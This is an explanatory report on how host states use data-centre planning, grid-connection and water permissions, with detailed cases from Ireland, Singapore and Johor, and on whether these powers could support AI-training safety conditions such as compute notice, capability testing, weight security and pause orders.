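# Data-centre permits, grid access and water limits as conditions host states can place on AI training

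## What a host state controls when a data centre is built

A data centre is a building that houses computer servers and the equipment that connects, powers and cools them. Almost all digital services run in data centres, and so does the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each data centre needs land, a large supply of electricity and often a good deal of water, and in most countries public authorities have some power over all three. Ireland, Singapore, the Malaysian state of Johor, Norway and Denmark have used such powers to stop, ration or reshape the industry, mainly to protect grids and water supplies and to secure local benefits. A newer question is whether a host state, meaning the country or province where a data centre stands, could use the same powers to make AI development safer.

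### Size, power and heat

The industry measures a data centre's size in megawatts (MW), by the most electricity it can draw at any moment. A narrower figure, IT load, counts only the power available to the computing equipment, not to cooling or lighting. A site drawing 100 MW uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, a conventional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW, while a large AI site can exceed 100 MW and use as much electricity as 100,000 households. *Data centres in Wales* (Woodgate, 2026), a briefing for the Welsh Parliament, puts the total capacity of data centres in Wales at 154 MW in 2024. Developers have a target of 349 MW for one planned site on Anglesey. The record size for a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to *AI energy use* by Epoch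 AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

Training explains much of this growth. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the long computation that repeatedly adjusts them until the model performs well. Each adjustment takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers spread over thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, that work at the same time and constantly exchange results. Packing the chips close together speeds up the exchange but concentrates the electrical load. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, one refrigerator-sized rack of AI servers could have the peak demand of 65 households by 2027.

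Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the IEA compares the heat output of one AI rack to that of 30 gas boilers. Air conditioning can cool ordinary servers, but racks this dense usually need liquid cooling, often with water. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, cooling takes about 7 per cent of the electricity at an efficient hyperscale site (the very large kind that cloud companies run) and over 30 per cent at less efficient ones. Operators can often use more water to save electricity, or the reverse. Climate also affects water use. Woodgate reports that a Google data centre in Dublin uses 400,000 litres of water a year and another in Idaho uses 3.4 billion.

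Inference means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. It can use the same chips as training, but operators arrange them differently. For training, they connect up to hundreds of thousands of accelerators into what amounts to one supercomputer, according to Hugging Face's *Power, Heat, and Intelligence*. For inference, they run smaller groups and add or remove capacity as demand changes. Some inference has to happen near the user because delay matters. Training involves no back-and-forth with a user, so a developer can do it wherever there is enough power. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single training runs already drew more than 100 MW.

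Epoch AI estimates that AI's total power demand splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, though an industry report that Woodgate cites attributes the larger part to training. Either way, a host state cannot tell from a data centre's size or chips how much training will happen there.

### The permissions, in order

A developer needs permission from several bodies, and one body's permission does not replace another's. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Data Centres Under the Environmental Spotlight*, a legal update on Malaysia from a network of law firms, is largely a warning that progress through the country's One-Stop Centre, which coordinates applications, is not planning permission or environmental clearance. The usual order is land, environment, grid and water, but the applications overlap. In Bridgend, South Wales, for example, the data-centre company Vantage has won approval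 for ten buildings on a former Ford engine plant site, with about four times the capacity of its 148 MW campus at Newport.

A developer first needs consent to use the land, which the local planning authority usually grants after a period in which the public can object. Sometimes a national minister decides instead. In England, for example, a developer can opt into the regime for nationally significant infrastructure (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*, House of Commons briefing). Objections at this stage can end a project. In Kota Damansara, in Malaysia, residents reportedly had seven days to object to a data centre instead of the 21 required by law. The council made the developer correct the notice and extend the period, and the local member of parliament joined the objectors. The developer's consultant then withdrew the application.

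Once an authority has granted planning permission, it has much less room to change its mind. In England and Wales, the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 lets it revoke or modify a permission only until the building work is complete, and it must compensate the developer. Courts can also overturn a permission if the authority's decision process was flawed. In one High Court case, the UK government conceded that a permission for a 775,000-square-foot data centre on the edge of London should not stand, according to Global Government Forum's *Data centres threaten UK’s ability to meet climate targets, fear MPs*. Two campaign groups had argued that ministers did not properly consider the site's electricity demand. Conditions attached at the start are much more durable, since they generally bind whoever runs the site later.

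Environmental approval may form part of the planning decision or be separate from it, as it is in Malaysia. There, the developer of a project in a listed category needs approval of an environmental impact assessment before starting the activity, and the conditions of that approval apply for as long as the site operates. The Department of Environment can issue a stop-work order, and anyone who breaches it faces a fine of RM100,000 to RM1 million and up to five years in prison. Directors may also be personally liable. In Wales, the regulator Natural Resources Wales issues pollution permits, and the Environmental Permitting Regulations 2016 let it vary, suspend or revoke a permit while a plant is running. This gives it continuing control over the operator, but only on matters such as emissions, waste and noise.

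Developers request grid connections early but often wait a long time for them. The company or public body that runs the network grants connections under rules set by an energy regulator or ministry. In May 2026 NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, had about 173 requests from new data centres, totalling more than 100 gigawatts (GW). The UK's existing data centres have a capacity of about 2 GW. Many of the proposed data centres will not be built, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, has said that the requests far exceed forecast need. NESO now favours projects that are ready to build, for instance those with planning permission, so the planning decision affects a developer's place in the queue. Vantage expects to have only about a fifth of its Bridgend campus running before 2032 because it lacks power. The Norwegian Board of Technology, which advises the country's parliament, reports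 that data centres hold 40 per cent of the grid capacity already reserved in Norway.

The grid connection is the easiest of the four permissions to write in a way that allows later intervention. Under a "non-firm" connection, the network operator may cut or reduce supply when the system is short of power, and the IEA recommends offering developers a faster connection in return for this flexibility. Ireland goes further and requires data centres to be able to supply power back to the grid. Similarly, under the UK government's voluntary Data Centre Covenant, "strategic" projects that pass tests on matters such as environmental standards and investment in skills get help towards a quicker connection.

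A developer that doesn't want to wait for a grid connection may generate power on site. According to news reports in May 2026, around 100 proposed UK data centres were looking into gas. In Wales, an on-site power plant would still need approval from the Welsh Government if it is between 50 and 350 MW, or from the UK Government if it is larger.

Water is the last of the four. Most data centres take it from the public supply, so a water company, a regulator, or both decide whether they can have it. By 2024 Malaysia's National Water Services Commission had received 101 data-centre applications for more than 808 million litres a day, and had approved 45 for about 142 million. Johor, one of the states involved, has since made water a limit on the industry's growth. Planning authorities can also deal with water. The water companies told Vantage that the local network at Bridgend had little spare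 capacity, and the plans require any necessary reinforcement to be in place before anyone occupies a building. An operator that wants to draw from a river or borehole needs an abstraction licence, which in Wales comes from Natural Resources Wales. The Water Resources Act 1991 allows the regulator to vary or revoke the licence, though the holder can object and may have a claim to compensation.

In all four, the host's position is strongest before the developer has spent its money. After that, an authority can usually act only on the grounds its powers cover, such as noise under a pollution permit or a shortage under a grid agreement. The host must also be willing to refuse projects, but many governments are competing for them. English planning authorities must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and the UK's five AI Growth Zones are meant to offer quicker grid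 connections and lower energy bills.

### Siting conditions and safety conditions

Everything described so far is a siting condition, meaning a requirement about a facility's effects on land, power, water or neighbours. The Bridgend rule about water pipes is one example. Another comes from Malaysia's investment ministry and applies to hyperscale sites whose owners want a particular tax allowance. These sites must be designed to use no more than 2.2 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour the computing equipment consumes, a ratio called water usage effectiveness. An inspector can check compliance from the meters without knowing what the servers are doing.

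A safety condition is a requirement about the AI systems that a developer trains in the facility. Four examples are specific enough to compare with the evidence.

A host state could require notice before any training run that will exceed a compute threshold. Regulators set such thresholds in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The duty to give notice could fall on the developer or on the compute provider, the company that runs the data centre and rents out its machines. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) develops the second option, in which providers check who their customers are, much as banks do. But customers are often under another government's jurisdiction. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that mandatory reports on foreign customers raise privacy problems and could make providers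 in the reporting country less competitive. For close allies, it suggests that providers report to the customer's own government, which would then share some information.

Dangerous-capability tests would establish whether a model can, for instance, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Before a training run starts, the new model does not exist, so testers would have to use its predecessor or a smaller version. During the run, they could examine intermediate copies if the developer saves them and hands them over.

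Security standards for model weights would aim to prevent theft, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's consent and strip out its safeguards. A host could require guards, access controls, staff vetting, and limits on how much data leaves the building. Of the conditions a host could set, security is closest to what infrastructure authorities already do. The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. POST's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?* (2026), a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, describes a bill that would require data-centre operators to manage risks such as cyberattacks.

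The authority to order a pause would let the host state halt a training run, for example after a worrying test result. Cutting the electricity would be a crude substitute, since it would also cut off every other customer in the building. After either measure, a developer that had saved the half-trained model elsewhere could continue training it in another country.

Whether a state can use its powers over land, electricity and water to control what a data centre computes depends partly on law, since a court may ask why the legislature granted those powers. It also depends on whether anyone outside the company can check what the machines compute, and whether the developer would go elsewhere. A water regulator has no reason to collect the information needed for conditions on AI training, and its staff may not be trained to judge it.

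### Why a host without its own developers might want this

Few states are home to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The United States can regulate such companies because they are based there, and the European Union can because they want to sell to its market. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that physical control of computing power could give other states a means of enforcement they otherwise lack. They mention that a state could run legal checks on a developer's data and algorithms when they arrive at a data centre, and refuse any that do not comply. Enforcing a law against machines in another state's territory is much harder, and that state may contest it.

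The argument from risk is that a catastrophe would not stay within the country where it began. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) consider India, Singapore, Brazil and other countries that most work on AI governance treats as marginal. If developers keep using cloud data centres to build highly capable AI, and some of the crucial ones are in these countries, then domestic rules there matter for everyone, whether or not the government intended it. The strength of this argument depends on how much frontier training such countries come to host.

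Hosts may also feel that they get too little for what they give up, and might well ask for more. Clark and colleagues cite a £10 billion campus at Blyth, in the north of England, that should create 400 full-time jobs on site. So far hosts have mostly asked for economic benefits. The Welsh minister Adam Price has said that Wales does not "just want to host hard infrastructure", but the benefits under discussion there are jobs, investment and skills.

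More than one state can have authority over a data centre. International law generally lets a state regulate conduct on its own territory and its own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) points out that a government can claim jurisdiction over a data centre without gaining control of the infrastructure or the data in it. American cloud companies operate a significant share of the world's data centres, so a host that demanded notice of a training run would often be dealing with a company that is also subject to US regulation, and the two governments might disagree about what it may disclose.

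## Ireland: grid connection in exchange for generation

In Ireland, the main conditions on data centres come through the grid connection, because the industry has become very large for the grid that serves it. Data centres used 23 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO), while urban households used 18 per cent. Ten years earlier the data centres' share was 5 per cent. The CSO's annual figures, in gigawatt-hours (GWh, or thousands of megawatt-hours), show growth in every year since:

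| Year | Data centres (GWh) | Share of metered electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 8% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 23% |

All other customers increased their consumption by 8 per cent over the decade, so data centres account for about three-quarters of the growth in national demand. The meter records have no category for data centres, so the CSO's statisticians identify them by searching for operators' names, reading industry reports and checking what business the biggest customers are in. They may miss some small sites.

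The load is also concentrated in Dublin, which has about 97 per cent of Irish data centres, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*, a law firm's summary of the current rules. A country with enough power stations may still lack the lines to carry enough electricity into one city, and engineers then call that area constrained. *Ireland's Data Centre Connections*, a legal briefing on the website Mondaq, puts Dublin's operating data-centre capacity at about 1,150 MW in mid-2025, the second largest in Europe. It also reports that EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, expects data centres to use 31 per cent of Irish electricity by 2034 in its median scenario. A parliamentary committee heard a figure of about 35 per cent by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

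### The 2021 direction and the halt around Dublin

EirGrid connects customers to the Irish grid if they need 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more, and ESB Networks, which runs the local lines, connects smaller ones. For a data centre, an MVA is close to a megawatt. The Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) sets the policy that both companies must follow. According to a parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2024), the CRU is independent and answers to a parliamentary committee, not to the minister.

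On 23 November 2021, after EirGrid advised it on network constraints and security of supply, the CRU issued a direction on data centres (CRU/21/124). It required the two grid companies to consider whether an applicant's site was in a constrained region, whether the applicant could bring its own dispatchable generation (power plant or storage that can be turned on when the grid needs it), and how flexible the site's demand was, including whether it could reduce consumption on request. They could offer a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system under these criteria.

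The CRU had considered doing nothing, which it expected to lead to shortages, and pausing new construction, according to Silicon Republic's *New directions for grid operators on data centre applications*. It held that a temporary halt on new connections would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy. It called its criteria "the most equitable solution", and Jim Gannon, one of its commissioners, said they left room for the sector to grow.

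The criteria nevertheless produced something close to a moratorium. *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, another briefing on Mondaq, attributes this to how onerous they were. Most developers wanted to build in and around Dublin, where the location test counted against them. The grid companies did not yet have to publish where capacity remained, so developers could not easily work out where else to apply. According to the consultancy DC Byte, as reported in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends' *Irsko se po čtyřleté pauze znovu otevírá pro výstavbu datových center*, only one of the larger planned projects went ahead under the 2021 rules. This count is second-hand, but law firms and the Irish press also describe the period as a de facto moratorium.

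Even so, data centres' electricity use rose by 91 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Capacity Media's *Regulator puts the brakes on Ireland's 23bn data centre market* reported at the time that the direction applied only to unsigned connection contracts. Companies that already had a contract could keep building and add servers to half-empty halls. The pause therefore shut out newcomers but at first did little to limit total demand. Growth slowed from 31 per cent in 2022 to 10 per cent in 2025, though it's hard to say how much of that was due to the direction.

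The CRU took four years to replace the direction. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, lists a call for evidence in 2022, a review of the responses in 2023, a consultation in 2024 and a proposed decision in February 2025. After the 2023 review, the grid companies also had to consider a new applicant's emissions and its contribution to decarbonising the economy, which the original criteria had left out.

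### The decision of December 2025

The CRU published its Large Energy Users Connection Policy (CRU/2025236) on 12 December 2025. Despite the title, it covers only data centres. For new applications, it replaces the 2021 direction, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), while the grid companies continue to process older applications under the 2021 criteria. A site's duties depend on its Maximum Import Capacity (MIC), the most power its contract allows it to draw from the grid.

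A data centre with a maximum import capacity (MIC) below 1 MVA is exempt from the generation requirement, although the grid companies still consider whether its location is constrained. From 1 MVA up to 10 MVA, the operator must install enough on-site generation to cover the whole MIC. The plant sits behind the meter, so its output reduces what the site takes from the grid. The operator must also be free to run it at any time except during routine maintenance. A diesel generator permitted only for emergencies would presumably not qualify.

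Almost every hyperscale site in Ireland falls into the largest class, 10 MVA and above. Developers in this class must provide dispatchable generation or storage at least equal to the MIC, either on site or "proximate". The CRU sets no distance for "proximate", but the plant must at least be electrically close, for example at the same network node. It needs its own grid connection and meter, and it cannot also serve as the site's emergency backup. Its owner must offer its output in the wholesale electricity market and take part in the capacity market, which pays plant owners for being available when the system is short of power. The data centre cannot start drawing power, or increase its draw to the full MIC, until the matching generation or storage is in place.

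Plants at these sites get less from the capacity market than other new plants do. The CRU had heard concerns that data-centre demand and the plants tied to it could distort the auctions, and that a plant that was never built would leave a gap in capacity. It therefore allows these plants to bid only for one-year contracts, while the standard contract for new capacity lasts ten years. Matheson's lawyers consider this a disadvantage. Developers can borrow against the income from a ten-year contract, but data-centre companies mostly cannot do so with a one-year contract, so they have to pay more of the cost themselves.

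In return, a data centre that meets its generation duty is exempt from Mandatory Demand Curtailment, under which the grid companies order customers to cut demand during extreme shortages.

A data centre of 1 MVA or more must match at least 80 per cent of its annual demand with additional renewable electricity generated anywhere in Ireland. Its operator can build wind or solar farms itself or sign a long-term purchase contract with a company that builds them. The operator must show a credible plan when it applies for a connection, and must comply in full within six years after the site is first energised.

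The CRU kept the 2021 location test but made it more precise. The grid companies now judge the particular location, but previously took what the CRU called a "broader regional approach", according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables*. They must also regularly publish information on where the network has spare capacity.

Data centres must report to the grid companies on their compliance with the renewable duty. If an operator fails to meet this duty or the generation duty, the grid company may reduce the site's MIC or make its connection non-firm. Matheson's lawyers expect any penalty to be temporary, though the CRU has not stated this. These powers matter because they continue after the data centre opens. A regulator is also more likely to cut a site's MIC than to disconnect it, because a cut doesn't shut down every customer in the building.

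The CRU also confirmed that "islanded" data centres, which connect to the gas network but not the electricity grid and mostly burn gas on site for power, are not in line with national policy. But it set no particular requirements for data centres that apply for a gas connection.

The final decision mostly follows the February 2025 draft (CRU/202504). The biggest change is the addition of the 80 per cent renewable rule. The CRU had raised a renewable requirement in an earlier round but left it out of the draft, so its return surprised Matheson's lawyers. The draft also based the location test on regions, according to Arthur Cox's briefing on the consultation, and treated the criteria as preconditions, so a grid company would have terminated any application that failed them.

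Developers did not strongly oppose the terms, and Digital Infrastructure Ireland, an industry body, welcomed the decision. After four years with almost no way to get a large new connection, even an expensive one was an improvement. A regulator that imposed the same terms where connections had been freely available might have met much more resistance.

### What a 100 MW applicant must provide

A developer that wants a 100 MW connection for a new data centre outside the constrained area falls in the largest class, so it needs 100 MW of "de-rated" dispatchable generation or storage. De-rating counts only the share of a plant's capacity that the system can rely on when electricity is scarce, and that share differs by technology. With illustrative factors of 90 per cent for gas turbines and 30 per cent for batteries that run for a couple of hours, the developer would need about 111 MW of turbines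 or 333 MW of batteries.

The renewable duty depends on the site's annual electricity use. A 100 MW data centre running at full load for all 8,760 hours of the year would use 876 GWh, or 2.7 per cent of Ireland's metered consumption in 2025. The developer must match 80 per cent of that, or about 701 GWh. A wind farm that produces 30 per cent of its theoretical maximum yields about 2.6 GWh a year for each megawatt installed, so the developer would need about 267 MW of new wind. If the data centre averages three-quarters of its capacity, the requirement falls to about 526 GWh and 200 MW of wind. Solar farms produce perhaps 11 per cent of their maximum, so they would need nearly three times the capacity of the wind farms.

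The two duties overlap a little, because renewable capacity can count towards the generation duty, also on a de-rated basis. If the 267 MW wind farm were close enough to the site and counted at 10 per cent, it would contribute about 27 MW, and the developer could build a smaller gas plant. A gas plant would probably still be necessary, since the wind does not always blow when the system is short of power.

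The developer must finish the dispatchable plant before the data centre can draw the matching power, but the wind farms can follow up to six years after the site is energised. With 40 MW of dispatchable generation ready, the developer could start with about 40 MW of servers and expand later. Wind output is matched to the site's demand over a year, so a windy month can make up for a still one. On a still night, the site would run largely on whatever power the grid had available, which in Ireland often comes from gas.

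Nobody in this process would ask what the servers are for, so a site that trained AI models would owe the same generating capacity as one that stored bank records.

### Applications, gas and existing sites

The CRU gave the grid companies until 31 March 2026 to submit their procedures for the new rules. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026), which developers need in order to apply, is dated 20 May. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules*, a law firm's analysis, points to an inconsistency in the policy over which wind and solar projects count. In one place, EirGrid accepts a project that already has a connection agreement or a live offer, but in another it requires the project to have applied through one particular process for new generators. Read strictly, the second rule would exclude a wind farm that had secured its connection earlier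 but never found a buyer for its power.

The government supports the approach but wants to change where data centres are built. Its Large Energy User Action Plan, published on 13 January 2026, favours putting very large users near renewable generation, including in "green energy parks", especially from 2030 onwards. DC Byte also expects large new connections to become harder to get in Dublin and sites in the midlands and west to become more attractive.

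In October 2026 an industry lobbyist was still complaining that grid connection delays deter developers from investing in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026). Computertrends suggests that new hyperscale projects are unlikely to be finished before the end of 2027, given the queues and the need to build a power plant alongside each one. It is therefore too early to judge the policy by its results. Developers who welcome the rules may still find that no bank will finance a project under them.

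The CRU has also found a way to change the terms for data centres that are already running. When a fault on the network makes the voltage dip, many data centres protect their equipment by switching almost instantly to backup power. The large, sudden drop in demand can destabilise the grid. EirGrid and its counterpart in Northern Ireland put the safe limit at a sudden loss of 900 MW, according to Mondaq's *Energy Update* on the proposal. Data centres in the Republic drew about 875 MW on average in 2025, according to CSO figures, so their combined demand is now close to that limit.

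On 22 September 2026 the CRU approved a change to the Grid Code, the technical rules that bind everyone connected to the transmission network. Five weeks after that date, large customers, including existing ones, must be able to stay connected through brief faults. Most could not do this when the CRU consulted on the change. According to Mondaq's *Energy Update* on the final decision, data centres that cannot comply must obtain a temporary exemption and accept a cap on the part of their demand that doesn't meet the standard. The exemption lasts 24 months for those that use the group process. They have six months to submit a compliance plan and must report on progress every three months. The cap is a monthly average, and short peaks may exceed it by up to 10 per cent. An operator that neither complies nor gets an exemption is in breach of its connection agreement.

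The planning laws described earlier give authorities very little power over a building once it is complete. In Ireland, however, a regulator imposed a new duty on finished, fully financed sites and limited their electricity until they complied. It could do so because every connection agreement already bound the customer to the Grid Code, and because the danger to the grid was specific and measurable. A host state that wanted to be able to add other conditions later would need a similar clause in the original contract.

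Some developers have planned their own gas plants. Art Data Centres has permission to build six data halls and a 120 MW gas-powered energy centre near Ennis, in the west of Ireland, at a cost of €1.6 billion. The permission dates from April 2024, before the new connection policy. That policy makes such plants more likely, since gas turbines are an obvious way to provide 100 MW of generation that can run whenever the grid needs it.

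### Councils and courts

Local opposition has had less effect on data centres than limits on grid connections have. In 2022 South Dublin County Council voted to exclude new data centres from its development plan, but the planning minister directed it to remove the exclusion. The national government had no similar way to overrule the independent energy regulator, whose restrictions on the same area lasted until the end of 2025.

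Two environmental groups and three individuals challenged the Ennis project in court, arguing among other things that the national planning commission, An Coimisiún Pleanála, had breached Ireland's climate law by approving it. Martin (2026), in *Data Centres, Climate Obligations, And Mathematical Argument Limitations*, explains the legal background. Section 15 of the Climate Action and Low Carbon Development Act 2015 requires certain public bodies to act consistently with national climate plans and objectives, as far as practicable. In the earlier *Coolglass* case, the Supreme Court had held that courts can enforce this duty and that it is more than a procedural checklist.

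The objectors wanted the commission to work out how much of the sector's emissions limit remained, calculate the project's emissions, and refuse permission if they did not fit. The High Court rejected this, finding that the decision fell within the range of outcomes that could be called consistent with the duty. The objectors lost on every other ground too, and in June 2026 the court refused leave to appeal, according to The Irish Times' *High Court green light for €1.6bn Ennis data centre* (2026). Mr Justice Richard Humphreys noted that the developer had arranged to buy renewable energy to offset its direct use, which in his view made the climate argument "inherently implausible". He also gave weight to the two years by which the litigation had already delayed the project.

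One of those groups, Friends of the Irish Environment, has since joined Friends of the Earth Ireland and the legal charity ClientEarth in challenging the CRU's connection policy itself. They filed the case in March 2026, and the High Court let it proceed in April. They claim the policy breaches the same climate law because it will raise emissions and lock in fossil fuels for decades (The Irish Times, *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy*, 2026). Campaigners also argue that new wind and solar farms will serve data centres instead of replacing existing gas-fired power (The Irish Times, *Environmental groups seek High Court review of fossil-fuel allowances for data centres*, 2026). The Ennis ruling may not help the CRU much, because it concerned a single project. The connection policy governs every new data centre in the country, and their combined emissions are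 much harder to dismiss as a small part of the total.

The hearing began in November 2026. The CRU's lawyers denied that the regulator had breached climate law and argued that its primary role is to protect security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). The 80 per cent rule is also meant to help Ireland meet its emissions targets, but it is still a rule about electricity.

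The CRU has shown that a regulator can make companies build a power plant and finance several wind farms in exchange for a grid connection, and can tighten the terms years later. But every one of those duties concerns the power system, so the CRU could justify each as part of its ordinary job. When the policy was still a draft, lawyers at Arthur Cox noted that connection rules must not discriminate between customers and that the law sets out when a grid company may refuse a connection. A regulator whose primary role is to protect the electricity supply would probably struggle to defend refusing a connection because a developer had not tested its AI model.

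## Singapore and Johor: pauses, water limits and displaced demand

Singapore stopped accepting new data centres in 2019. The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, had cheaper land and power, and its running data-centre capacity grew from about 10 MW in 2021 to 1,110 MW by mid-2026. Johor has since set limits of its own, mainly over water. Many operators treat the two places as one market, so a rule on one side of the strait affects what companies build on the other.

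### A pause through land

In 2019 Singapore told the industry that it would temporarily stop releasing State land for data centres and allowing new ones on existing State land. This followed a surge in approved capacity, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), an answer to parliament. In five years the government had approved 14 data centres on industrial State land with a combined IT capacity of 768 MW, up from 12 with 307 MW in the previous five years.

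The state owns most of the land in Singapore, so the government could act much as a landlord would, whereas Ireland's halt depended on an independent energy regulator. The official purpose of Singapore's pause was to study how the industry could grow within the country's climate commitments, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* (2024).

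During the pause, companies could still build what the government had already authorised (Data Center Dynamics, *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*). Singapore had about 1,000 MW of IT capacity in more than 70 data centres in 2021 (MTI, *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, 2022), and its total capacity was over 1,400 MW by February 2026 (MDDI, 2026). The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the increase probably came largely from projects approved before the pause. Equinix, an American operator that won 20 MW in the first allocation after the pause, did not expect to open its site until early 2027 (The Straits Times, *Equinix to Build 6th Data Centre in Singapore With 348M Investment*, 2024).

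### From pause to ration

The review ended around the start of 2022, and MTI announced that the government would be "more selective" from then on. The government now allocates most new capacity through a call for application, in which companies submit competing proposals for a limited number of megawatts. The Economic Development Board (EDB), which attracts investment, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media, run the calls. EDB (2022) set out the terms of a pilot call, and EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023) named the winners. EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) set out the terms of the second call, and EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) gave the result.

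Both calls set a maximum power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.3, cooling and other overheads use 30 per cent as much electricity as the computing equipment.

| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Capacity offered | Not stated at launch | At least 200 MW |
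| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW (July 2023) | 200 MW (August 2026) |
| Proposals received | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Maximum PUE at full load | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Green energy | A plan, with no minimum | At least 50% of capacity |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance; Equinix; GDS; Microsoft | Digital Realty; Equinix; Keppel Data Centres; ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |

Applicants in both calls also had to commit to efficient servers and to the top grade of Singapore's green building certificate for data centres. The second call's green-energy condition is stricter than Ireland's in one respect. Its examples of eligible sources are biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen and ammonia, fuel cells with carbon capture, and solar panels on the building. They do not include a contract with a distant wind farm, which would count in Ireland.

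Officials have a lot of discretion in the rest of the assessment, where they judge proposals "holistically" on what each would do for Singapore's economy and its position as a hub. In 2022 the strategic criterion was mainly about international connectivity, but by 2025 it also covered Singapore's standing as a trusted hub for AI. Companies therefore competed partly on promises that had little to do with the building, such as research partnerships and training programmes. With more than 20 proposals for four places, the agencies could choose the applicants that offered the most. None of the published criteria concerns how a company tests or secures its AI models.

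MDDI (2026) told parliament in March that the industry had no "pre-determined upper limit", only resource constraints and climate commitments, and that a Digital Infrastructure Act on efficiency was coming. In May 2024 the government announced that it aimed to provide at least 300 MW more (MTI, *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise*, 2025). Companies with unusually valuable proposals can also apply through a separate scheme. All four winners of the second call will build on Jurong Island, an energy and chemicals hub where the government has set aside 20 hectares for a data-centre park of up to 700 MW, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*. The EDB will consider whether to hold another call in 18 to 24 months.

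Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, reports that one winner, Digital Realty, plans to use its site for AI inference, high-performance computing and business customers. That is a sensible use of scarce capacity close to users.

### How much of Johor's growth came from Singapore

Johor's growth is clear, but it is hard to measure consistently because property consultants count capacity in different ways. The 2021 figure for Johor and the 2025 projection come from JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* (2025). The rest of the Johor figures come from another consultancy, Knight Frank, as reported in The Star's *Johor anchoring regional data centre boom* (2025) and EdgeProp's *Johor leads Asia Pacific data centre pipeline* (2026).

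| Year | Singapore, running | Johor, running | Johor, including planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 1,000 MW | 10 MW | – |
| 2025 | – | 500 MW (projected) | 5,800 MW |
| 2026 | 1,118 MW (Knight Frank); over 1,400 MW (official) | 1,110 MW | 9,652 MW |

The last column includes projects that may never be built. The 2026 figure adds Knight Frank's pipeline of 8,542 MW to the capacity already running.

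The consultants agree that Singapore's pause started the boom. DC Byte's *Johor* describes the state as a "spillover market" that emerged at the peak of the moratorium. Knight Frank attributes the overflow into Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam to Singapore's strict controls, according to w.media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up*. Vacancy rates for colocation space, which operators rent out to other companies, fit this account. In 2026 they were 0.7 per cent in Johor and 4.9 per cent in Singapore, but 20.5 per cent in Jakarta and 23.3 per cent in Bangkok, which suggests that tenants wanted space close to Singapore rather than anywhere in the region.

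Some companies have projects in both Singapore and Johor. GDS won capacity in the pilot call and also builds in Johor. Microsoft, another winner, has announced a cloud region in Johor Bahru, the state capital, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. The EDB praised the pilot winners for "linking with offshore DCs to complement Singapore's capacity". The Singaporean government therefore seems to have seen some displacement as useful, since Singapore kept the connections and headquarters while Malaysia supplied the land, power and water.

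By a rough calculation, the restrictions could have displaced about 800 MW of demand. Singapore approved about 154 MW a year in the five years that MTI counted. At that rate, it would have approved about 1,080 MW from mid-2019 to mid-2026, but its two calls awarded only 280 MW. The shortfall is close to three-quarters of the capacity running in Johor today, but only about 8 per cent of Johor's total including planned projects. The true pre-pause rate was probably higher, since the five years include part of the pause, and AI would have raised demand further. But even at three times the rate, the shortfall would be under a third of Johor's total including planned projects.

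Causes other than Singapore's pause must explain most of Johor's pipeline. JLL credits lower costs and government support as well as location, and DC Byte mentions land and power. Knight Frank's *Data Centre Research Report* (2023) noted that cloud companies were opening dedicated regions in smaller Asian markets instead of serving them from Singapore or Tokyo, and they might have done so without any pause. Price matters too, though perhaps less than expected. Higher electricity rates in 2025 threatened to raise operating costs in Johor by 10 to 14 per cent, yet Knight Frank found that "all regional operators" still wanted to enter. By 2026 a JLL manager in Malaysia was saying that Johor had "clearly grown beyond just being a spillover market" (TechNave, *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026*).

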